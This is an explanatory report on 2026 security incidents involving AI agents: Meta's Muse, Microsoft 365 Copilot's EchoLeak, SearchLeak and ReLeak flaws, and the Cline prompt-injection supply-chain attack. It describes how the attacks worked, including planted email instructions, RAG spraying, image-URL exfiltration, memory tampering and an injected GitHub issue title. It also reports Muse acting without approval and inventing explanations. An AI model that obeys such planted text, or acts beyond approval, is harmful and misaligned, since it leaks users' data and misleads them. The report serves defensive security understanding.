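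People who favour openness can argue that users have a claim to the machine. *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026) quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who called Muse groundbreaking partly because "each user gets their own entire persistent Linux VM". Someone who rents a server normally expects to be able to read what is on it. Users also have a practical interest in the files, which determine how an agent with access to their mail and money will behave.

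Secrecy would also be a weak defence, since research cited by NIST shows that a few fixed questions can be enough to extract a system prompt. Only one of millions of users has to succeed and publish the result. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtains everything except the key, and security engineers have since applied the idea to other systems. Meta had already made part of the design public. Two weeks before James's post, Sheasha had disclosed the agent's internal name (Hatch), the Linux software that isolates the runtime cell, and examples of the system calls that Meta blocks.

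Internal instructions can also show outsiders what a company might not advertise. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that instructions the magazine reviewed tell Muse to map its users and their contacts, including people who do not use Muse, and to share anonymised insights across Meta's system. Without access to these instructions, the public would have had to rely on Meta's own summary.

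However, the files also help attackers. Instructions planted in an email are more likely to work if they name the right tool and use the format the agent expects, and the skill folders contain both. The scripts for the runtime cell could help someone build a copy and practise breaking out of it where Meta cannot see the failed attempts. Honest researchers gain the same advantage, and Meta wants their help. On launch day it opened Muse's bug bounty to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

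A large collection of files is also likely to contain things that nobody meant to include. James found a complete copy of Codex, the coding agent made by Meta's competitor OpenAI, although Muse apparently used only a small sandboxing tool included with it. The copy did no obvious harm, but it suggests that Meta had not removed files the agent didn't need. Such a collection could just as easily contain a forgotten password or key.

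The arguments for openness are convincing for the manuals and instructions, because a design that is safe only while nobody reads them would not stay safe for long. They do not apply to working keys for other systems, which Meta should keep out of the cell whether or not it offers an export. The names of unreleased connections are a commercial secret, and disclosing them may embarrass Meta without putting users at risk.

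### Shared chats in public records

In October 2026, the security company Claroc showed that Muse was exposing users' private information to strangers. Muse let users share a conversation or other page through a web link. Claroc found more than 6,800 of these links in public data, according to *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026), an article on the news site Futurism. The pages included loan applications, bank transactions, corporate revenue documents and a workplace holiday calendar.

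Many services share documents through links that are too long to guess. Anyone who has the link can open the page, so the link works like a password. Meta's links also contained a random string, but it was in the wrong part of the link, the hostname, which comes between "https://" and the next slash. Each shared chat had its own hostname containing the chat's title and the random string, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026).

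Before a browser can open a page, the computer has to look up the hostname in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. Some companies collect records of these lookups and let researchers search them. Meta put the random string in the hostname, so a single visit to a shared chat could put the entire secret into a searchable database. These records would not have revealed the string if Meta had put it after the slash, because that part of a web address does not go into the lookup. The researchers had expected collecting the links to take real effort, but "it took one query".

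News reports differ on what the figure of 6,800 counts. Washenko (2026) writes in Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* that researchers accessed 6,800 conversations, while Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) refers to 6,800 addresses in DNS records. The second wording is safer, because an address can be found without opening the page, and not every page was sensitive. The figure is also a poor guide to how many people were affected, since one user may have shared several chats and one chat may concern several people.

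Radar Digital reported that Claroc's 40 test pages stopped opening after Meta suspended the feature, but their addresses remained on record. The titles in those addresses can still reveal what a conversation was about, and Meta cannot delete them from databases it doesn't own.

A conventional mistake in the design of web addresses exposed these pages, and Meta could correct it without changing the model. Users had chosen to share the pages, though presumably with particular people. A stranger could find the links by searching, without breaking in or talking to Muse. The model had not leaked anything unprompted, and nobody had manipulated it.

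Meta had made an even simpler authorisation mistake with an earlier product, its Meta AI chatbot. TechCrunch reported in July 2025 that the chatbot's servers gave each prompt and answer a number, and a user who changed the number in a request could receive somebody else's prompt and answer because the servers did not check whether the user was allowed to see them. The security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia reported the flaw privately, and Meta fixed it in January 2025 and said it had found no evidence of abuse.

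### A home address, private messages and two bank balances

Other complaints concern what Muse did on its own. In late September, a user named Matt Robb posted screenshots of a sale on Facebook Marketplace. Muse had negotiated a price with a buyer, given out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used an authorisation Robb had given earlier.

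According to Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, the buyer was an ordinary customer who needed no trick to get the address. A seller has to tell a buyer where to collect an item, so giving out the address was a normal step in the task. The problem was either the timing of Robb's approval or the lack of it. If he had allowed Muse to handle the whole sale, Sentinel may have had no reason to stop the message, though a careful human assistant would have checked with him before sending it.

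A second dispute began when Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., wrote that Muse had read his private messages without permission, which Meta denied. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) tested the claim by adding code to his own Mac app that tried to open the database of Apple's Messages app. The operating system blocked it, and an attempt to go through another program produced a warning that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse had probably not read the database without permission. He also found that Muse had clearly made up its first explanation, so its account was not reliable evidence.

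Muse can also reach messages by routes that Reece's test did not cover. In November, tests by Reuters and others confirmed that Muse could read messages from the encrypted app Signal on Android phones and Macs. The Japanese technology blog 男子ハック summarises the tests in *Meta「Muse」で情報漏洩の懸念。他人のものに見える口座残高を通知か* (2026). The same request was refused on an iPhone. Muse read the messages after the device had decrypted them to show to its owner, so it did not break Signal's encryption. It read notifications on Android and used the accessibility and screen recording functions on the Mac.

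It is unclear whether users knowingly let Muse read their messages. A Meta employee who received a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's Signal message wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague found that Muse had notification access by default on Android. Meta's spokesperson replied that Android users must opt in to such access and Mac users must confirm it in the system settings, according to Ma's (2026) Fortune article, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*. Both sides may be right, because Meta's employees test versions that the public does not have. It is well established that Muse can read the messages, but the claim that it does so without consent is still an allegation.

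Another employee was chatting with Muse about weather and tides for fishing when it added that his balance was $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He said that he had never shared bank account information with Muse or discussed banking with it. Muse suggested that a different employee contact a seller about a coffee table that had nothing to do with him. Staff worried about a "cross-account context leak", in which text from one user's conversation enters another's.

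A member of Meta's AI team offered a different explanation. Meta had given Muse built-in prompts to start conversations between sessions, and these apparently led the model to hallucinate, or present false statements as facts. He wrote that the model tended to invent things about uncomfortable subjects such as finances and security, and that other people had received updates on Bitcoin balances.

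Ma writes that the strange messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but does not say who confirmed this. 男子ハック summarizes the same Reuters investigation more cautiously. It reports that Meta said most of the suspicious notifications were invented and that the company had dealt with the problem, but that Reuters could not establish whether Muse had sent anyone else's confidential data. Meta's statement leaves open whether the remaining notifications were real.

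The balances are still more likely to be invented than real. Language models easily produce amounts that are exact to the cent, so the precision is not evidence of a real account. The separate virtual machines should also make it hard for one user's files to reach another. But Muse sends some data out of the machine to run the model, and a mistake in that shared part of the system could mix up two conversations.

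Meta could determine whether the model made up the figures in any particular message by checking the text the model had received just before. If the two balances were in that text, Meta's software had supplied them, and Meta would have to explain where they came from. If they were not, the model made them up. Neither case would require an attacker, but only the first would expose another person's data. The second would be a reliability problem, though it could still cause harm if, for example, a user moved money because of a false balance.

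### Montana's investigation

On November 23, 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading an investigation of Muse by several states. His office did not name the others. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), it sent Meta a civil investigative demand, which attorneys general use to formally request documents before deciding whether to sue. The investigators want to know whether Meta broke the state's consumer protection laws through poor safety and security in Muse.

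The demand covers how Meta uses Muse users' data and whether it creates a profile or page "for every person in the user's life". It also covers minors and how well age checks work. Meta offers Muse only to people aged 18 and over, as ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) noted at the launch, so any use by children would mean the checks had failed.

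Knudsen called the reports "troubling allegations", and the announcement contains no findings against Meta. The evidence for the allegations is uneven. The internal instructions that TIME reviewed support the concern about profiles, but they do not by themselves prove how Muse handled each user's data or that the practice is illegal. The concern about bank balances rests on posts by employees, and Meta attributes what they described mainly to hallucination. The shared chats that Claroc found are the best documented exposure of real users' data, because the researchers could open the pages.

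Consumer protection law can apply even if nobody attacked the product, because the question is whether the company took enough care with its customers' data. Meta has 30 days to answer, until about December 23. Its records could show whether the two bank balances belonged to anyone, which neither the employees nor Reuters could tell from the messages alone.

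## Breaking into Muse and out of its virtual machine

James and the researchers who collected shared chats got what they wanted from Muse without breaking in, but other people attacked the software around the model, including the virtual machine, the Mac app and the built-in browser. Four reports of weaknesses in this software became public between September and November 2026. Where the cause is known, it was a conventional programming mistake that an attacker could exploit without persuading the model to do anything.

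None of the four reports includes a confirmed victim. But they show how much an attacker could gain from one person's machine, because Muse keeps that person's conversations, files and logins in the same place.

### A container inside a virtual machine

The kernel is the central program of an operating system. It controls the memory, the disks, the network connections and what every other program may do. Muse's runtime cell is a container, a closed-off group of programs that shares a kernel with the rest of the computer. If the kernel has a flaw, a program in the container may be able to take over the whole computer.

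In Muse's case, that computer is itself a virtual machine, simulated on a physical server. The server is called the host, and the virtual machines on it are called guests. Each guest has its own kernel, so a program that takes over a guest still does not control the host. Meta's hosts use KVM, the part of Linux that lets one server run many guests. In a virtual machine escape, a program in a guest gets into the host or another guest.

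An attacker who starts in the runtime cell has to escape the container and then the virtual machine to reach Meta's systems or other users. Sentinel, the program that approves Muse's outgoing actions, and the user's stored credentials are outside the container but inside the virtual machine.

### Escapes found before the launch

In the weeks before Muse launched on September 8, Meta's engineers found several ways to escape its virtual machines. Koebler (2026) reported this in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, citing one unnamed person at Meta and internal documents and posts. At least one of the flaws could have let an ordinary Muse user read sensitive internal Meta databases. It is unclear which databases, but if they served Facebook or Instagram, the flaw could have exposed data about people who had never used Muse.

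An attacker could open an account and have Muse run a program designed to escape its virtual machine. This would not require deceiving the model, because running programs for users is part of its job. A cautious model might refuse code that looks like an attack, but attackers can disguise code. The virtual machine is supposed to contain even a hostile agent.

According to Koebler, at least one of the escapes was related to a KVM flaw that became public in July. This was probably Januscape (CVE-2026-53359). A guest could use it to gain full control of its host on both AMD and Intel processors, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). An attacker could also crash the host and every other customer's virtual machine on it, according to Linux Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*. The flaw affected any company that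 ran strangers' virtual machines on KVM, whether or not it offered AI.

Running agents for end users was new to Meta, however. Three executives wrote to the infrastructure staff on September 18 that it was "a fundamentally different paradigm". They also mentioned growing awareness of the risks from agents themselves. Koebler connects this awareness with recent incidents in which agents from OpenAI and other companies hacked outside systems. An agent that can write attack code might break out of its virtual machine even without a hostile user, for instance to reach something that would help it finish a task.

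The executives described a "mad dash" by several teams that began on August 27, twelve days before the launch, after "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes". The matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and security staff worked nights and weekends. Besides fixing the flaws, the teams reduced the amount of software that agents could reach and restricted the network addresses that Muse's hosts could contact. The network restriction would help even after an escape, because a program that got onto the host could reach fewer of Meta's services.

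The unnamed source told Koebler that security teams had to produce fixes quickly and without delaying the launch, which led to "half-baked protections being rushed out". Many senior engineers supposedly considered a massive data breach inevitable. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was "proud of the work we've done to make it safe, secure and private".

The internal post supports the source's claim that the work was rushed. According to the post, the effort took a "handful of weeks and weekends", which is more than twelve days, so some of the work probably continued after Meta opened Muse to the public. It is harder to judge whether the protections were half-baked, because the post does not establish their quality and the prediction of a breach is one person's report of what colleagues believed. Koebler also notes that a security push before a major launch is not necessarily unusual.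 Meta found these flaws itself, before the product had any public users who could have been harmed.

### The zero-day in the Mac app

On September 22, TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Meta had not yet commented or issued a patch. A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known before the software's maker has a fix for it.

This zero-day was in Muse's Mac app, which Meta had released on September 17, and was unrelated to the virtual machine escapes. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher who once worked for NASA and the National Security Agency, disclosed it on September 21. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that Meta fixed the app within a day, so the TechRadar report was soon out of date.

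An undocumented setting in the app determined which server turned the user's dictation into text. Any program running under the user's account could change this setting to an attacker's server. The app would then send that server the recordings, along with the token that identified the user to Muse. Anyone with this token could control the victim's agent. Wardle demonstrated this by using a hijacked session to get the location of a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan on it. Meta fixed the problem by removing the setting from the public version of the app.

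David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs stressed that the flaw was not a remote exploit, because the attacker first had to run a program on the victim's Mac. Wardle answered that this is often easy, since criminals trick people into pasting harmful commands into their own computers. The attack might therefore still depend on persuading the user rather than the model.

Arntz (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI assistant has a zero-day*, written for the security company Malwarebytes, agrees that the flaw could not compromise a clean Mac. He explains that it was still serious because a hijacked agent may provide access to passwords, documents and chat histories through a single login that is already open, while ordinary data-stealing software has to find them one by one.

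The separate virtual machines offered no protection against this attack, because an attacker with the token looks like the user and isolation cannot keep users out of their own machines. Columbus notes that Wardle's flaw worked without defeating Muse's defences in the cloud. An attacker who controls the user's session may even be able to give the approvals that Sentinel requires.

An attacker with a stolen session could also reach an employer's systems, because employees can connect a work account to Muse themselves. Columbus found that Muse shows individual users what their agent has done but gives a company's security staff no central view of it. After a theft, the company might not know which of its services the agent could use. Neither Columbus nor Arntz mentions a victim of the flaw, which was public for about a day before the fix.

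### The September bug bounty flaw

On September 25, the news site The Information reported another flaw, which could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine and exposed sensitive personal information. According to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), the flaw had not been public before, and an outside researcher had reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme.

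This rules out Wardle's zero-day, which had been in the news for four days and concerned the Mac app. It was not James's file system export either, since he had only obtained files from his own machine. The September reports therefore covered three separate matters, which are easy to confuse because all three concern access to a Muse user's data.

Reuters reported that Meta at first rated the bounty flaw SEV-2, its third-highest severity level, and added a clearer safety warning to Muse. A warning can lead users to connect fewer accounts, which leaves an attacker with less to take. But it does little during an attack, because users usually cannot see that one is happening.

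The warning's usefulness depends on the cause of the flaw, which is not publicly known. If the cause was a bug in an ordinary program, Meta had to fix it, and user caution could not replace that fix. A standing warning would make more sense if the attack relied on Muse following instructions planted in text, because no single fix can rule that out. It is also unclear when Meta fixed the flaw and whether anyone had exploited it.

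Isolation between users would at best have limited the damage, because the flaw let an attacker into the virtual machine itself. The boundary around that machine could protect other people but not its owner.

### One web page and three flaws

On November 20, the security firm Nebula Security (NebuSec) published an attack in which a single malicious web page could take over a user's Muse machine. The firm develops an AI system that searches software for flaws, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing striking results. But its earlier publications describe serious flaws it found in Chrome, Firefox and the Linux kernel, including one that had been in every major Linux distribution since 2011.

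NebuSec described the attack on Muse in two reports, *Hacking Muse, Stealing Private Chats Through Browser Use* and *Inside Meta Muse*. According to the German website KIberblick, the researchers exploited three flaws in turn (*Meta Muse: Eine Webseite kaperte den Agenten*, 2026).

The first flaw was in Chromium, the browser software that Muse uses for side tasks such as turning web pages into PDF files. When Muse exported the researchers' page, the page could run their program inside the container. Sentinel then misclassified certain outgoing requests, so the user's conversations and stored memories went to an outside server without an approval prompt. Finally, a flaw in the Linux kernel let the researchers escape the container and gain full administrator rights over the virtual machine.

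They could now reach the user's saved files, the credential store and Sentinel. NebuSec developed the kernel attack with its own automated tool, and the attack worked in more than 99.9% of tests, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab in *ИИ больше нельзя верить* (2026).

None of the three flaws required the model to obey planted text. The model only had to open a page and export it, which a user might ask it to do with a recipe or an invoice. An attacker could try to trigger the visit through prompt injection, with a request that would look harmless, but a link that interested the user would also work. Even a model that recognised every hidden instruction would still have opened the page. KIberblick concludes that developers have to patch every tool that opens outside content as they would an ordinary browser.

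The attack also bypassed the safeguard that hides passwords from the model. Columbus explains that Sentinel inserts the real credential only when a request leaves for the outside service. This does not protect the credential store from someone with administrator rights over the machine that contains it.

The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that NebuSec said each of Muse's controls had worked as designed. That is a generous description. Sentinel is meant to stop data from leaving without permission, but it let private chats through, so its rules were wrong if it followed them. The container depended on the kernel, and Sentinel ran in the same virtual machine, so when the kernel failed, Sentinel was exposed too. Meta had built several layers of defence, but the last flaw gave access to most of them at once.

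The researchers did not get out of the virtual machine to the host or into other users' machines, according to The Hacker News. SecurityLab makes the stronger claim that they were unable to. The weaker wording is safer, since an attack that stops at a boundary does not prove that no way through exists. Still, the result is better evidence that Meta's repairs worked than the spokesperson's statement is. Researchers with a strong record in kernel flaws controlled a Muse machine completely and stopped at the boundary that Meta had hurried to strengthen twelve weeks earlier. If an escape like Januscape had still worked, an attacker could have added it to the chain and continued to the host.

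Separate machines therefore confined each break-in to one person, but did not limit how often an attacker could repeat it. If a thousand users had asked Muse to export the same malicious page, the page could have taken over all of their machines. Each machine already held most of what a thief would want from its user.

Meta plans to introduce a "Confidential VM" later in 2026, which is meant to restrict the company's own access to users' data. Because it protects the machine's contents from the host, it addresses a different risk from NebuSec's attack, which came from inside the machine.

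The demonstration took place in a laboratory. NebuSec says that Muse's team fixed all the flaws before the reports came out, which would mean by November 20. Meta had not publicly confirmed this when The Hacker News wrote about it the next day. KIberblick reports NebuSec's statement that no real users were affected, while The Hacker News notes that the firm did not say whether anyone had accessed user data before the repairs. NebuSec can vouch for its own tests, but it would need Meta's records to know whether someone else had found the same flaws first.

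### Changing what an agent remembers

NebuSec's researchers could alter Muse's conversations and memories as well as copy them. An agent's memories are notes about its user that the software can add to the text the model reads in later sessions. Muse stores them as plain text, so a program with permission to change the files can influence conversations long after the user has closed the malicious page.

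Suppose one note contains the bank account number a user pays rent to, and an attacker replaces it. The next month, the user asks Muse to pay the rent, and Muse prepares a payment to the attacker. Sentinel may ask for approval, but the amount and purpose look right, and few people would check an account number they believe they supplied themselves.

Software that searches for prompt injection would have little to detect in the false note, because it is a plain statement with no instruction. The model would be using a stored fact as its developers intended, without having been persuaded of anything improper.

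Planted text can poison an assistant's memory without any software flaw, and better training can make this less likely. Training does not help when a program writes to the memory files directly, as in NebuSec's attack. Both attacks could leave the same note, so a user could not tell from the note alone whether the model or the software had failed.

Fixing the browser and the kernel prevents new break-ins but does not undo changes that an intruder has already made to a user's memories. To find those changes, Meta would have to compare the memories with an earlier copy kept outside the virtual machine, because an intruder with administrator rights could have altered everything inside it.

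The same problem affects an investigation. Someone who suspects a break-in would read the conversation history to see what the agent did and who asked for it. NebuSec's researchers could rewrite that history, so a normal-looking transcript would not show that the machine was safe.

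## The email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data

Unlike NebuSec's attack on Muse, an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in office programs such as Outlook and Teams, worked only if the model followed planted instructions. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could steal a company's confidential data by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to click anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

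The attack also relied on several ordinary mistakes in the web software around the model. Microsoft fixed them before the disclosure and reported no victims. But in 2026, researchers disclosed at least three more sets of flaws that could make Copilot leak data.

### How a stranger's email got into an unrelated answer

Copilot answers questions about a company's business using retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches the company's data for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which bases its answer on them. According to Aim's own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email, so a stranger's text can reach the model alongside internal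 documents.

Suppose an employee asks Copilot how much parental leave the company offers. If the attacker's email appears to be about leave, the search may return it along with the real policy. The email contains instructions disguised as an ordinary office request. They lead the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the web address of an image. When the browser tries to load the image, which doesn't have to exist, it sends the information to the attacker's server, as in the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app.

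The attacker cannot know what the employee will ask. Many search systems of this kind convert each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar subjects, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. An email about one subject would come up for only a few questions. Aim's researchers therefore wrote one long email with sections on many staff matters and repeated the instructions in each section, a technique Ravia calls RAG spraying. They did not know how Copilot's search worked, but it returned their email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often an employee's question would have set off the attack.

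Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click anything. Copilot's search read the email by itself, and browsers load images automatically. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email, but the attacker only had to wait for this, since people who have an assistant at work use it regularly.

Anything in the model's context could leak, including the earlier conversation and every file the search had returned. But a web address can hold only a limited amount of text, so a single answer was more likely to leak a password or a few figures than a whole mailbox.

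### Four protections that failed

Microsoft had anticipated attacks like this. Its first protection was a classifier, a program that checks incoming text for instructions aimed at an AI. Aim's researchers got past it by addressing the email to its human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Office email is full of requests, so blocking every email that contains one would make Copilot useless for email. Ravia adds that developers have too few examples of real attacks to train a classifier well.

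The second protection was a filter that removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that allows a link's address to go either right after the link text or further down. Microsoft's filter recognised only the first form, so the attacker could have shown the employee a link that leaked data when clicked. The filter also missed images written in the second form, so the attacker did not need the employee to click anything.

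Copilot's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images and other content, should have stopped the image from loading. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many of Microsoft's own services were, and one of them, part of Teams, would fetch any web address it was given. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. Aim had first found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

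Copilot also normally names the documents behind an answer, which could have alerted the employee to a strange email. The researchers wrote in the email that its reader should never refer to it, and the model complied. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, write that the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

### What came from the model and what came from the web

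The filter and the list of permitted sites failed for conventional reasons. Programmers have long known that a filter must cover every way of writing what it is meant to remove. The Teams relay is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to make a request for them. Both mistakes could have occurred on a website without a language model, and a programmer could fix both without changing the model.

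Correcting either mistake would have stopped this automatic leak. If the secret cannot be sent out, it stays in an answer to an employee who is allowed to read it. Reddy and Gujral compared possible defences and similarly expected a strict policy on images to prevent the automatic leak. They did not expect labels that mark outside text as untrusted to prevent it. Their comparison is theoretical. They mention "our tests" in a sentence about it, but state elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

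The model followed a stranger's instructions, and blocking every way to send data out would not fix that. For example, an email could make Copilot give an employee the wrong account number for a supplier. Ravia considers this the core of the flaw and calls it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation makes the model use internal data without the user's consent. He compares Copilot to a program that any user can start but that runs with an administrator's rights.

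That comparison makes Copilot another confused deputy. Unlike the compiler at Tymshare, Copilot went wrong because the model treated the text of an email as a command instead of information. EchoLeak is therefore a clear case of prompt injection, which the Instagram takeovers were not.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application, but Willison, in a blog post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, described it as an extended variant of an attack "we've seen in a dozen different products already". Both descriptions can be right, because the attacks Willison had in mind sent data out when the user clicked a link, while Aim's needed no click. Willison attributes all of these leaks to what he calls the lethal trifecta: a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can send data out.

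### When the assistant's user is the victim

At Instagram, the attackers talked to the assistant themselves. An outsider could not open a chat with a company's Copilot. The person in the chat was a real employee who had logged in properly, asked an honest question and had a right to see every file Copilot retrieved, so authentication and authorisation both gave the correct result. Two-factor authentication or a proof of ownership could stop the thieves at Instagram, but would have made no difference with Copilot.

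An attacker who sends an email never sees the assistant's answer, so they can't reword the request after a refusal, as someone chatting with the assistant could. They learn that the attack worked only if data arrives, which is why Aim's researchers tried to cover so many subjects in advance.

In return, the attacker gets the employee's access, which is usually far wider than what a public support chat offers, and can easily send the same email to thousands of people. Training staff not to open suspicious messages would not have stopped the attack, because Copilot could read the email while it sat unopened in the inbox. As far as Ravia knows, no setting that administrators could have changed would have prevented it either.

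Detection can be even harder when the assistant runs entirely on its maker's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. A planted email contained instructions for the agent to search the inbox for sensitive data and then visit a web address containing what it found. Because the agent made that visit from the servers it ran on, the user's browser and their employer's monitoring software might have no record of it.

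### Four months to a fix

Aim contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April, about three months after the report, though they write of "emergency patches". Microsoft reserved an identifier for the flaw on April 9 and published it on June 11, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

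Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But customers also could not have fixed it themselves during those four months, even if they had known about it.

exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Ravia also writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft is in the best position to know, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. Its records are less likely to show an attacker who had found a different relay. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless describe EchoLeak as the first known case in which prompt injection was "weaponized" to steal data from a working product. That wording could suggest a real theft, but only researchers are known to have carried out the attack.

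Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both rated it as an attack that needs no account and no action by the victim. This slightly overstates how easy the attack was, since someone had to ask Copilot a question first.

### Similar leaks in 2026

In June 2026, the data security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in Copilot that an attacker could exploit by getting a user to click one link (CVE-2026-42824). Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the link, which led to Copilot's search page on Microsoft's own website. A search page's address can include the search terms, so a link can open the results directly. Copilot treated any text in that part of the address as a request from the user and carried it out. An attacker could therefore put a request in a link and send the link to an employee, who would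 have little reason to distrust a Microsoft address.

In Varonis' demonstration, Copilot searched the employee's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image address. Subject lines can be valuable because some services put login codes in them. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so by then it had already requested the image. The content security policy allowed images from Microsoft's search engine Bing, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address, as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

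Conventional mistakes contributed more to SearchLeak than to EchoLeak. The page's software presented the instructions as the user's own words, not as text from a retrieved document that the model should have distrusted. Even a model that ignored every instruction in an email would therefore have had reason to follow them. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database again chose 7.5.

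Varonis found another Copilot leak, CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with planted memories. Microsoft fixed the leak on its servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, published in August.

The closest successor to EchoLeak came from the same research team, which had become Cato AI Labs after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim. On December 3, 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented three new zero-click attacks. Each began with an email that the victim did not have to open and that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how the data then got out:

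- Copilot put the data into an image address, and Bing fetched it.
- Copilot saved a document that contained a link with the data in it, and the data left when Microsoft's background software processed the file.
- Copilot ran a program that sent the data directly to an outside server. It can run code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that was supposed to have no network access, but the researchers got around the restriction.

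The first route suggests that Microsoft had fixed particular paths without removing the general weakness. SearchLeak had already used Bing as a relay, and Microsoft fixed it by mid-June, before Cato reported its three flaws between July 29 and August 20. The other two routes relied on Copilot's ability to save files and run code, so a stricter rule about images in the chat window would not have stopped them.

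Microsoft's defences against prompt injection blocked none of the three attacks, and Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells products meant to stop such attacks, so it has an interest in a pessimistic conclusion. The number of reported flaws also depends on how many people look for them. But the same team got past the same kind of protection more than a year after EchoLeak, which is good evidence that Copilot still could not reliably separate a stranger's instructions from its user's.

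Microsoft repaired the code-running flaw, which it scored at 8.6, on September 17, at most 50 days after Cato's report. It took roughly 12 to 16 weeks to repair the other two, not much less than for EchoLeak, and finished on November 15. Faisal's article first says that Microsoft "says no customers were affected", but later attributes a weaker claim to Cato, that it knows of no affected customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) also names Cato as the source. The weaker claim is less reassuring than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak because Cato does not run Copilot and would have no direct way to see an attack on someone else's mailbox.

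## The Cline coding assistant and the tampered software release

All the known attacks on Copilot were demonstrations by researchers, but in February 2026 someone published a tampered version of the coding assistant Cline. They had probably obtained the credential to publish it through instructions planted in a bug report, which an AI agent read. The tampered version installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who had never dealt with the first.

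Cline is an open-source assistant that writes and edits code. It is available as an extension for code editors such as VS Code and as a command-line program. The security researcher Adnan Khan privately warned its developers of a flaw almost seven weeks before the tampered release. They acted only when he made the flaw public, and then overlooked one credential.

### An agent that read strangers' bug reports

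Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, a site where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". On December 21, 2025, they added an automated job that started Anthropic's model Claude whenever a new issue arrived, to analyse it and write a first response.

*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes the settings that made this dangerous. Any GitHub user could trigger the job, and the software copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt. Claude could also run commands on the temporary machine GitHub provided for the job. A stranger could therefore try to make Claude run commands by filing an issue with a prompt injection in its title.

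Khan tried this on his own copy of the project. His title looked like a technical notice and told the agent to install a helper package before it continued. Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt. A package can contain commands that run automatically during installation, so the model never had to approve or see the harmful commands. The package also seemed to come from Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub makes code from a stranger's copy of a project available under the original project's address.

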